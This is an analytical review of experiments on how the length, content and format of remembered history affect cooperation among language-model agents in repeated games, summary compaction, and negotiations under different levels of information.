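Under the first description, a game has a 0.99<sup>499</sup>, or about 0.7%, chance of reaching round 500, so only about five of the 756 games would have got that far. The average game would have lasted about 99 rounds. Fewer than half of the games (0.99<sup>80</sup>, or 45%) would have reached round 81, when an 80-round window is first full.

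The second description is most likely correct: the program always played 500 rounds, and the 99% appeared only in the agents' prompts. Liu and colleagues quote an agent's reasoning from round 500 of a game, and they treat each run without history as 500 separate one-round games. They also count 378,000 pieces of reasoning, which is exactly 756 × 500, or one per round if every game ran to the end.

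The agents' incentives were the same either way, since an agent can act only on what it has been told about the chance of another round. But the length of the games affects the averages. Rounds 101 to 500 make up 80% of a 500-round average, whereas only 37% of games with a true 1% risk of ending after each round would reach round 101. Agents that settle into permanent mutual defection therefore have lower average scores the longer the experimenter runs the game.

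This can be corrected for using the appendix, where Liu and colleagues report payoffs in which each round counts 1% less than the one before it. This weights every round by the chance that a game with a true 1% risk of ending after each round would have reached it. The decline remains with this weighting but is noticeably smaller. GPT-OSS-20B's average weighted payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 193 points with two rounds of history to 134 with 80, where mutual cooperation brings 200 and mutual defection 100. Without the weighting, it falls from 189 to 114. For GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, the weighted payoff falls from 9.88 to 6.00 and the unweighted one from 9.78 to 4.75.

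### Agents with short windows against agents with long ones

In the games described so far, every player had the same window, so the results can't show whose memory reduced cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore ran some games with unequal windows, using five of the seven models. In the trust game, Player 1 saw two rounds and Player 2 saw 80. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for four of the models.

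| Model | Both see 2 | Player 1 (sees 2) | Player 2 (sees 80) | Both see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

The agent with the longer window cooperated less in every pair, including the one that used Llama-3.3-70B (12.9% compared with 32.2%). Except with Mistral-7B, the agent with the shorter window cooperated less than it would have with a partner whose window was equally short, and the agent with the longer window cooperated a little more than it would have with a partner whose window was equally long. An agent's window therefore affects its partner's cooperation as well as its own.

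The trust game isn't ideal for this comparison because only one of its two players can gain by defecting against a cooperator, and Player 2 always had the long window. Part of the gap could therefore come from the players' roles rather than their window lengths. Running the same games with the windows swapped would show how much of the gap is due to role.

The public goods game avoids this problem because it gives all three players the same payoffs, and its results are more mixed. In groups with one agent that saw two rounds and two agents that saw 80, the short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, and the long-memory agents contributed 5.0%. With Mistral-7B the rates were 70.6% and 48.8%. But the gap was only 5 points with Gemma-3-12B and 1 point with Llama-4-Scout-17B, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always contributed, whatever its window. Liu and colleagues say long-memory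 agents spread distrust through a group. Llama-4-Scout-17B doesn't fit this account, since its mixed groups contributed more (89% and 90%) than its groups where everyone saw two rounds (83%).

Liu and colleagues see the lone short-window agent's continued contributions as a point in favour of short memory, but contributing left that agent with fewer points than its partners. In the GPT-OSS-20B group, the three agents together contributed an average of 0.477 points a round, and each got back half of that total, about 0.24. The agent with the short window kept 0.623 points and ended with 0.86, while each of its partners kept 0.95 and ended with 1.19. If it had never contributed, it would have been sure of at least 1 point. A short window may help a group in which every agent has one, but others can easily take advantage of an agent that no longer sees their past failures to contribute.

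These games also suggest how much the main results might change if someone repeated the experiment. Groups of three GPT-OSS-20B agents that all saw 80 rounds contributed 5.2% of the time in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over its three runs. In the runs for this comparison, groups with the same description contributed 21.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, so close agreement between three runs does not guarantee that other runs will give similar results.

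### Agents that can move away

Hishiki and colleagues studied 100 agents that, unlike the players in these games, could leave. The agents all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and occupied a square 500 units wide whose opposite edges join up. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and moved up to 20 units. It then played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent within 50 units, and closer neighbours' choices affected its score more. Before this weighting, each agent gained 1 point from mutual cooperation and lost 1 point from mutual defection. An agent with no neighbours in range scored 0, so being alone was better than mutual defection.

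The prompt also gave most of the agents a personality, described by scores between 0 and 1 for psychology's "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores varied at random around 0.5, which the prompt described as the human average. Hishiki and colleagues ran ten trials at each history length with personalities and three without.

| Rounds remembered per opponent | Cooperation rate, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation rate, without | Neighbours, without |
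|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 0.834 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.7 | 0.750 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.5 | 0.509 | 7.1 |

Agents with personalities gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators when they had no memory. When they remembered one round, groups formed, defectors invaded them, and they broke up and formed again. When they remembered three, the agents soon scattered and almost all defected. Among agents without personalities, cooperation declined much more slowly, and groups continued to form and collapse even with three remembered rounds.

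Hishiki and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of personalities, in which agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defect more readily and their defections make the others distrustful. In the trials with one remembered round, agreeableness did correlate with cooperation (*r* = 0.55), and neuroticism correlated weakly with defection. But the instruction to explain each decision in terms of personality and past interactions may also have overridden Gemini's usual readiness to cooperate, even in agents with average scores. A trial in which every agent scores 0.5 on every trait would help to separate the two explanations.

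To see how agents interpreted their memories, Hishiki and colleagues used a program to rate the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' explanations, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with three rounds. It also fell in the first 30 steps, from +0.49 to −0.09, and they conclude that the model itself tends to interpret longer memories more negatively. The early figures only weakly support this conclusion, because half of the agents began as defectors and the records therefore contained many defections from the first step. Sentences that report defections sound negative, so agents with longer memories may have scored lower simply because they had more defections to report.

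The result so far comes from one model. An earlier version of the study also included a small Gemma model, but Hishiki and colleagues have withdrawn those results until they can validate them.

### Why the first remembered round had opposite effects

In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma games, letting agents see one past round instead of none raised cooperation to at least 99% with every model. The same change cut cooperation from 90% to 26% in the social simulation. Several differences in experimental design could explain why the results differ, but nobody has run an experiment to reconcile them.

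The results may differ partly because "no memory" means different things in the two studies. An agent without history in Liu and colleagues' games knows nothing about its counterpart's behaviour, but one in the simulation still sees its neighbours' current moves and can stay close to cooperators. That is roughly the information one round of history provides in a two-player game. If having no memory in the simulation is equivalent to having one round in Liu and colleagues' games, the simulation starts near the peak in cooperation, and we should not expect a further rise. This would explain the missing rise but not the size of the fall, because moving from one round to two hardly lowered cooperation in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

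Another difference is that Liu and colleagues' agents reason before they choose, whereas Hishiki and colleagues' agents give their move first and then explain it in a sentence or two. When Liu and colleagues told their agents to answer without reasoning, the seven models cooperated between 87% and 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with no history, compared with 3% to 82% when they reasoned first. The 90% cooperation in the simulation is therefore about what one would expect from agents that answer straight away, and because cooperation started so high, it had little room to rise.

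The size of the fall depends more on whether the agents have personalities. Remembering one round instead of none lowered cooperation by 64 percentage points among agents with personalities, but by only 13 among those without. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no personalities.

Accidents were much more common in the simulation too. The program reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 3% at every step, and each agent dealt with many others. Suppose an agent has 18 neighbours who all mean to cooperate. The probability of at least one accidental defection among the 18 current moves it reads is 1 − 0.97<sup>18</sup>, or 42%. Three remembered rounds with each neighbour add 54 more moves, and the probability that these include an accident is about 80%. Two players with a 1% error rate need an 80-round window to reach the same probability. A three-round history with many neighbours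 may therefore expose an agent to as many accidental defections as a very long history with one partner.

Finally, agents in the simulation can move away from a neighbour that defected once, and the program keeps the record of that defection for as long as the two stay apart. Two players who must meet in every round, by contrast, get repeated chances to test whether the other will cooperate again. When agents could remember one round instead of none, the number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 3.8, leaving far fewer meetings in which trust could have recovered.

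### How far the results extend to newer models

Unlike GPT-4, some later models forgive defections. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. They did about as well as the best of these, and in some cases better. Singh describes the models as nice (they were not the first to defect), quick to answer a defection, and generous afterwards. When an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds. A long record should harm such agents less, because a single defection doesn't set off an endless exchange of defections, but the tournament did not test history length.

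Models also differ widely when they see the same amount of history. According to Hishiki and colleagues, *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) identified distinct strategic profiles for particular models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models played ten-round games against each other and against fixed strategies, with the full history in every prompt. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, with Anthropic's models all between 69% and 72% and Google's between 8% and 57%.

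Differences this large make it risky to assume that the memory curse applies to a model nobody has tested for it. The seven models that Liu and colleagues tested had public weights, and the largest has 120 billion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the models that Fontana and colleagues used are older than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. A ten-round game with the full history in view can't show how these two newer models would behave with 80 rounds of history, or whether they would have cooperated more if they had seen only two. In the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time with ten rounds of history and 12.6% with 80, so a ten-round test would not have revealed the drop.

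## Experiments that change the content and format of the history

When Liu and colleagues widened an agent's window from two rounds to 80, the prompt got longer, it usually contained more defections, and the agent had more to consider in its chain of thought. Any of these changes could have reduced cooperation. To separate their effects, experimenters have to change one and keep the others the same.

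### Replacing real rounds with invented ones

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a model play 500 rounds of the trust game with an 80-round window. In each prompt, most of the window held invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points, and the rest held the latest real rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. The last column comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two real rounds.

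| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, then 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The prompts behind the first two columns were equally long, so a long prompt doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the history, not its length, causes the decline. The last column makes that conclusion less certain. All five models cooperated more with the invented rounds in view than with the two-round window alone, so besides removing old defections, the invented rounds also gave the agents a reason to expect cooperation. That expectation could have hidden any harm done by length.

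GPT-OSS-20B provides a cleaner comparison in the traveller's dilemma. It cooperated 41.8% of the time with 78 invented cooperative rounds and two real ones, and 42.0% with two real rounds alone. For this model, the invented rounds made no difference, unless a harmful effect of the longer history almost exactly cancelled the effect of their cooperative content.

The benefit of the invented rounds of mutual cooperation shrank quickly as more real rounds entered the window. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 45.6% of the time with 20 real rounds and 60 invented ones, but only 11.6% with 40 of each. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 10.6% of the time with 40 of each, about the same as when it saw only the last 40 real rounds (11.8%). The invented rounds were always the oldest, so they may have had less effect because of their age or because they no longer made up most of the record. Scattering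 them through the window would show which explanation is right.

Mistral-7B is an exception. With 40 invented rounds, it cooperated 28.5% of the time, less than with a fully real record. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

These rates don't measure how much a false record changes a single decision, because the window also held real rounds from the agents' own play. Both agents saw the same favourable record, and if its invented rounds led them to cooperate early on, the real rounds became cooperative too. The 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B is therefore the result of both agents cooperating early and continuing to do so.

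A second version of the test changed only the content of the invented rounds. In the traveller's dilemma, one history showed both players always claiming 5. The other used claims drawn from the distribution in real games, with every 3 changed to a 2 and every 4 changed to a 5. With two real rounds at the end of the window, replacing the all-cooperative history with the mixed one cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1% and Mistral-7B's from 52.4% to 28.8%. This is the best evidence that recorded defections matter, because both histories were invented and 80 rounds long.

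Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell only from 99.0% to 94.5%, although it was just 35.3% with the model's real record. Turning its claims of 4 into claims of 5 may have made the mixed history look more cooperative than the real one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated in nearly every round with either history. Liu and colleagues treat this as immunity, but agents running on these two models almost always claimed 5 in ordinary games with long windows. If the program drew each model's invented claims from that model's own games, the mixed histories for these two models contained hardly any low claims that could have reduced cooperation.

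### The number of visible rounds in the prompt

These models are unlikely to have trouble reading 80 short result lines. But the prompt also states how many past rounds the agent can see, and this number could affect the agent's choice even when there are no results to read.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7% of the time with no history. With a window of one round, the agents earned exactly 200 points a round in every run, the payoff for mutual cooperation. They must therefore have cooperated even in round 1, when there was no past round to show. Unless the program put something else in the empty history space, the two opening prompts differed only in the number of visible rounds, which was 0 in one and 1 in the other.

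An agent that can't see past rounds may conclude that its counterpart can't either, and so can't retaliate. Some of the jump in cooperation between no history and one round may therefore come from what agents expect the other player to remember, rather than from the record itself. An experimenter could test whether larger numbers of rounds also have this effect by showing agents the same record and changing only the number stated in the prompt.

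### Words in the agents' reasoning

Liu and colleagues counted words in the chains of thought of five models to test whether recorded defections make agents more suspicious or only less willing to cooperate. Wary words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with 80 rounds in view as with two (0.89 to 1.07 times as frequent). Cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer in every model, by 7% in Llama-4-Scout-17B and 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues infer that long histories weaken the intention to cooperate without producing paranoia.

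The counts fit that account, but they would look much the same if the agents' writing only reflected how the game was already going. Agents with long windows spent more of the game in mutual defection, and an agent in its 300th round of mutual defection has little cooperation to write about. Showing that the reasoning changes first would require comparing what agents write just before cooperation breaks down with what they write at the same point in games where cooperation continues.

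Liu and colleagues also calculated a forward-looking ratio. They divided the number of forward-looking terms, such as "future", "long-term" and "mutual benefit", by the combined number of forward-looking and "history-following" terms. The history-following terms include "risk", "retaliate", "pattern" and "consistently". With 80 rounds in view, the ratio averaged 0.504 in the model-game pairs that kept cooperating and 0.340 in those that didn't.

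One of their own examples shows how rough this measure is. In round 121 of a traveller's dilemma, a Llama-4-Scout-17B agent decided to keep claiming 5 because a lower claim might provoke retaliation and reduce both players' later payoffs. This reasoning is forward-looking in the ordinary sense, but the quoted passage contains "consistently" twice and "risk" and "retaliate" once each, against a single forward-looking term, "future". Its ratio is 0.2, well below the average for the pairs in which cooperation declined. The prompt may also raise the ratio, because it tells every agent to consider its "long-term objective", and repeating that phrase counts as using a forward-looking term.

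Some of the models that kept cooperating mention defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning with an 80-round window. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that these models notice the evidence of defection and override it. However, games with almost no defections contain little such evidence to override, and an agent also mentions defection when it works out what would happen if somebody defected. For example, after 80 rounds of perfect cooperation, the Llama-4-Scout-17B agent considered cooperating "unless the other player defects".

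### Training a model on forward-looking reasoning

Word counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, so Liu and colleagues tried to produce that reasoning by fine-tuning Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Mistral-7B was a natural choice because its cooperation had declined in all four games.

The training examples came from six models' reasoning in the public goods game. A keyword filter removed about 28% of the material, and Llama-3.3-70B then scored a sample of 12,000 pieces for forward-looking content, coherence and attention to the specific history. A further word check and the removal of near-duplicates left 1,843 pieces, of which 1,751 were used for training. The table gives Mistral-7B's percentage cooperation rates before and after training.

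| Game | 2 rounds, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds, before | 80 rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |

Cooperation rose in all four games, although the training covered only one. The model also did about as well as before on general tests. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 35.4%, and its scores on three other tests changed by less than one percentage point.

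Liu and colleagues chose training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. At that rate, only about 35 of the 1,751 training examples would have ended in defection. A model could learn from them to think about the future, or simply to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cooperation also rose when the model saw only two rounds of history, which suggests that training made it more cooperative in general, since a remedy that only countered the effect of long histories would have changed little there.

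Liu and colleagues argue that success in untrained games rules out simple imitation of the training answers, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In the public goods game, the code for cooperating is A0. They write that the prisoner's dilemma used other labels, but the prompt format they print uses A0 for cooperation in both that game and the trust game. A model that had learned only to answer A0 would do perfectly in both. The traveller's dilemma is a real test, because A0 is the lowest claim and the cooperative claim is A3. Cooperation there rose from 16.6% to 95.9%, so the model learned more than a label. It may still have learned to pick whichever option is best for everyone, without getting better at reasoning about the future.

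A second model, fine-tuned on cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning, would help to settle this. If that training worked equally well, the reasoning style would not be the cause. Liu and colleagues report no such control.

In the reported games, the tuned model also played only against copies of itself, never against a defector. In three of the four games those copies almost never defected, so the model had almost nothing to forgive or punish. An agent that cooperated unconditionally would have produced the same results and would be easy to exploit.

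In the traveller's dilemma, with windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, one or two of the eight runs at each length ended in a race to the lowest claims. These few runs show that the tuned agents don't always cooperate unconditionally, but also that their forward-looking training didn't get them out of such a race once it had started. Games against a player that always defects, and against one that defects once and then cooperates, would show whether the model forgives only when doing so is worthwhile.

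### Choosing without written reasoning

If reasoning about old defections makes agents defect, they should cooperate more when they don't reason. Liu and colleagues reran all their games, instructing agents to output only their move. The most striking change was in the trust game with 80 rounds of history visible, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use much of their reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

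Liu and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect by reporting, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most. Their full results are more mixed. With 80 rounds in view, reasoning lowered the cooperation rate in 17 of the 28 model-game pairs, made no difference in seven, and raised it in four.

These figures don't yet show whether reasoning makes the decline worse, because agents that reason may also cooperate less with short windows. That depends on how far cooperation falls as the window grows from two rounds to 80. With reasoning, it fell by more than 10 percentage points in 16 of the 28 pairs, compared with 11 without reasoning. The difference comes entirely from the five non-OpenAI models, which account for nine of these pairs with reasoning and four without.

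The two OpenAI models declined about as much with reasoning as without it. GPT-OSS-20B lost 71.5 points in the prisoner's dilemma in both conditions, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 85 points in the trust game with reasoning and 89 without. OpenAI trained both models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to give no explanation may have hidden the reasoning without stopping it. If they did answer without reasoning, written reasoning isn't necessary for the decline.

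Reasoning before answering sometimes raises earnings substantially. In the public goods game with 80 rounds in view, Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it answered directly, and each player earned 1 point a round. With reasoning, it contributed 53.0% of the time and earned 1.26 points. With two rounds in view, the gap was larger: it earned 1.37 points with reasoning and 1 without. In the traveller's dilemma with two rounds in view, Llama-4-Scout-17B earned 4 points a round without reasoning, which suggests that both players kept claiming 4. With reasoning, they nearly always claimed 5 and earned 4.97. An agent that answers directly seems to settle into a habit, which can help or hurt depending on the model and the game.

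The three-round column of the results without reasoning looks wrong. Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate in the public goods game is 79.2% at three rounds and 0% at every other window length. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game is 100% at one and two rounds, 60.9% at three, and 100% again from five onwards. Several other models' results also jump at three rounds, and most of these odd values are close to the results *with* reasoning at that length. Most likely, an error in the program or the table put results from agents that did reason in this column. The comparisons above use windows of two and 80 rounds, so this error would not affect them.

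### Transcripts, tables and narratives

The experiments described so far all used a bare list of results. Goodyear and colleagues kept the whole history in view but changed its form. Their agents were drivers who repeatedly chose between routes whose travel times depended on traffic, a setting copied from an earlier experiment with people. The history was either a full transcript or a cumulative record, covered either the agent's own choices or everyone's, and reported either payoffs or regret. The researchers tested all eight combinations.

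The researchers measured how stable the drivers' choices were and how close they came to equilibrium, where no driver can gain by switching route. Agents did better on these measures when they read the cumulative record instead of the transcript, regret instead of payoffs, and only their own choices instead of everyone's. Regret helps because a driver can't tell from a payoff of 60 points whether the other route would have been faster, whereas a regret of zero means that there was no reason to switch.

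More surprisingly, agents did better with less information about others. In one example from the study, 13 of 18 drivers took one route and five took the other. If all 13 see these numbers and move to the emptier route, it will have 18 drivers in the next round. Identical agents that read the same record are likely to reach the same conclusion, so information that would help one driver can lead all of them onto the same route. This is a possible explanation, but the result shows only that choices were less stable when agents could see everyone's moves.

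A transcript is longer than a cumulative record and also contains the agent's earlier reasoning, which could lead the agent to repeat old plans or mistakes. Padding the cumulative record to the length of the transcript would separate the effects of these two differences. Goodyear and colleagues' drivers were more stable with a cumulative record, but many of Liu and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when their history was a list of results, which is a similar format.

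These findings are compatible, because play can be stable and close to equilibrium without being cooperative. Permanent mutual defection, for example, is both stable and an equilibrium. Similarly, the routing game exhibits Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver's journey when each driver chooses the route that is best for them. On such a network, a format that brings drivers closer to equilibrium can also lengthen their journeys.

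Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested format directly in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds with the standard payoffs. The history appeared either as a table or as sentences such as "In round 1, you chose...", with or without statistics on each player's cooperation rate, total and average payoffs, and the number of rounds that had ended in each outcome. These statistics could all be calculated from the full record, which stayed in view. The researchers ran each version 30 times with each of four models.

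The format of the history made little difference to cooperation. GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 percentage points less when the history was written in sentences than when it was shown in a table, and adding statistics to the sentences raised cooperation by 1.8 points. The largest difference between any two formats was 2.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and neither was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, 13.8 points, but its runs varied so much that this wasn't significant either.

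Ye and colleagues found a far larger effect when they changed the format of another part of the prompt, a short description of a player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. When they changed this description from a paragraph to a bullet list, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 77.7 percentage points. Two studies of memory could therefore get different results simply because they describe their agents differently.

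The format of the history affected Claude Haiku 4.5 more when it played against scripted opponents. Adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation rate by an average of 11.4 points across four such opponents, compared with 2.3 points when it played against itself. Ye and colleagues average the absolute sizes of the changes, so random variation inflates the 11.4-point figure. Even so, the results against copies may understate the effect of format against an opponent that behaves differently.

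The longest history in these games was nine rounds, which is short enough to notice that a counterpart defected twice without the help of statistics. Statistics could be much more useful when the history runs to 80 lines. Testing this would require an experiment that combines the four formats with several history lengths.

Ye and colleagues varied the amount of history in a simulation where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted on a social network for 15 rounds. With three of the four models, agents that remembered four rounds instead of two interacted more with others who shared their opinion. Their stance assortativity, which is 0 when opinion has no bearing on who interacts with whom and 1 when agents interact only with those who agree with them, rose by 0.063 to 0.092. It hardly changed with the fourth model, GPT-5.2. The agents had no payoffs to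 protect and no reason to punish anyone, so more memory can affect whom agents interact with even outside a social dilemma.

### What repeated compaction loses

Compaction replaces the history with a summary, so it can remove information, whereas adding statistics to a complete record can't. In a long interaction, the agent may compact its history many times, with each new summary drawing on the previous one instead of the original rounds. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, point out that researchers usually test compression on a single long text and almost never measure the harm from repeating it.

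Suppose each detail has a 90% chance of surviving each time a model rewrites its summary. After ten rewrites, only about 35% of the details (0.9<sup>10</sup>) remain on average. Comparing each summary only with the previous one would understate this loss.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. Independent losses can't produce this pattern, because each compaction leaves fewer details to lose. At a 90% survival rate, the first compaction loses 10 of every 100 original details, but the tenth loses only about four. For errors to accelerate, each summary would have to make the next one worse, for example by turning a guess into a stated fact that later summaries build on.

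They also derive a limit that applies to any form of compressed memory. If the right answer to a question contains *H* bits of information, the summary holds *B* bits, and there are *N* possible answers, then the chance of a wrong answer is at least

(*H* − *B* − 1)/log<sub>2</sub> *N*

whenever the summary holds less information than the question requires.

If a counterpart is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of 80 rounds, there are 2<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of moves, and recording the exact one takes 80 bits. An agent that tries to reconstruct the sequence from a 20-bit summary will make at least one mistake with a probability of at least (80 − 20 − 1)/80, or about 74%. The number of defections has only 81 possible values, so seven bits are enough to store it. A short summary can therefore preserve how often a counterpart defected but not when. Timing matters to a strategic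 agent because a counterpart that defected in the first 20 rounds and one that defected in the last 20 call for opposite responses.

A model also has to write the summary before it knows which details will matter. For example, a counterpart might promise in round 7 to share a large gain in round 60 if the agent cooperates until then. If the program compacts the history in round 40 to "both players have mostly cooperated", the summary is accurate but omits the promise. The agent then loses that reason to cooperate until round 60, and it can't notice if the counterpart breaks the promise. Colaco and Lahjouji show that a summary written without knowledge of the question has to divide its limited space among all the questions that might arise, while one written for a known question can use all of it for the answer.

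The replaced-history test roughly indicates how much such omissions could affect play. When 78 lines of cooperation replaced 78 lines of mostly defections, Llama-3.3-70B went from almost never cooperating to almost always doing so. A summary that left out old defections might have a similar effect, and one that kept only the defections might have the opposite effect. But a sentence in a summary may not influence the model as much as 78 separate lines.

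Colaco and Lahjouji argue that being able to recover discarded material usually matters more than choosing carefully what to discard. A program can make recovery possible by keeping the full transcript in persistent memory and searching it when a question comes up. The promise from round 7 would then survive any number of compactions, although the agent would still have to search for it at the right moment. Losing material is rarely a problem in simple games, because the results take up little space. It is more serious in negotiations, where messages take up most of the space and a single sentence can contain a commitment.

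## Experiments that give agents information about their counterparts

A negotiating agent reads old messages largely to work out what the other side wants and whether to trust it. Some experimenters instead put this kind of information in the prompt, telling the agent its counterpart's limits or priorities, or how the counterpart treated earlier partners. The experiment then tests how well the agent uses knowledge that a good memory could have given it.

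### Three levels of information

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell goods for about seventy people, and the agents closed 186 deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses this marketplace to introduce the problem of who should have access to a user's reservation price, the worst price the user would accept. A buyer's agent needs this figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it could use it to judge how much more to ask.

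Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three games. In the main runs, copies of one model played against each other, and each was told to maximise its own gain. The table shows what each agent knew at the three levels of information.

| Level | Resource trade | Bargaining over one item | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Its own values | Its own value or cost | Its own value or cost |
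| Coarse | Also which resources the counterpart prefers | Also whether any price would suit both sides | Also the order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost |
| Full | Also the counterpart's exact values | Also the counterpart's exact value or cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

In the main trade game, each agent holds plenty of the resource the other prefers. Both can see the stocks, and they have eight messages to agree on an exchange. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and values X at 20 a unit and Y at 80. B has one unit of X and two of Y, and values X at 70 and Y at 30. If they swap two for two, A gains 2 × (80 − 20) = 120 and B gains 2 × (70 − 30) = 80, for a total of 200, the most they can achieve. If A gives only one X for two Y, A's gain rises to 140, B's falls to 10, and the total falls to 150.

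An agent that knows only how B ranks the goods can tell that a swap makes sense, but not whether B would give two Y for one X. If it knows B's exact values, it can tell that B would still gain from that trade. In a similar market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved half of the possible gains with the least information and all of them with coarse information. With full information, A got two Y for one X, and the agents' combined gains fell to 75% of what was possible.

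That negotiation is only one example, and on average Claude Sonnet 5 did better with full information. The next table compares results with coarse and full information for the models with the clearest changes. Trade and auction figures are percentages of the maximum total gain, and the bargaining score runs from 0 to 1.

| Game | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
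| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In the trade game, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the gains when they knew only the ranking, so exact values could improve their trades very little. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had more gains left to find. In markets where B had more room to bargain, exact values helped GPT-6 Sol's B agents gain 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while its A agents lost 22.5. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both sides gained.

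The instructions probably encouraged the hard demands. They told every agent not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and told agents with exact values to calculate the counterpart's gain from each possible trade. Only agents with full information could follow the second instruction. The agents also never met again, so a greedy demand could not damage a later deal.

Exact values helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with full than with coarse information, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Adding resources also changed how much the agents could pressure each other, so the difficulty of finding good trades may not fully explain the result.

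### Who gets the gains

In the bargaining game, a seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v* take turns to name a price. Any agreement creates the same total gain, *v* − *c*, and the price *p* only divides it. Erdogan and colleagues score an agreement as

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>,

which is 1 for an equal split and falls towards 0 as the split becomes more unequal. A failed negotiation scores 0. With up to six messages, full information raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

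A low score can reflect an uneven split rather than missed deals. Grok 4.7's agents reached a deal in 80% of negotiations with coarse information and in all of them with full information, but their score fell because one side took nearly everything. Among agreements, the score was 0.17, which corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4. The side that made the first offer usually got the larger share. Grok 4.7's sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did. Whether full information is better for this model therefore depends on whether the goal is to close deals or to split the gain evenly.

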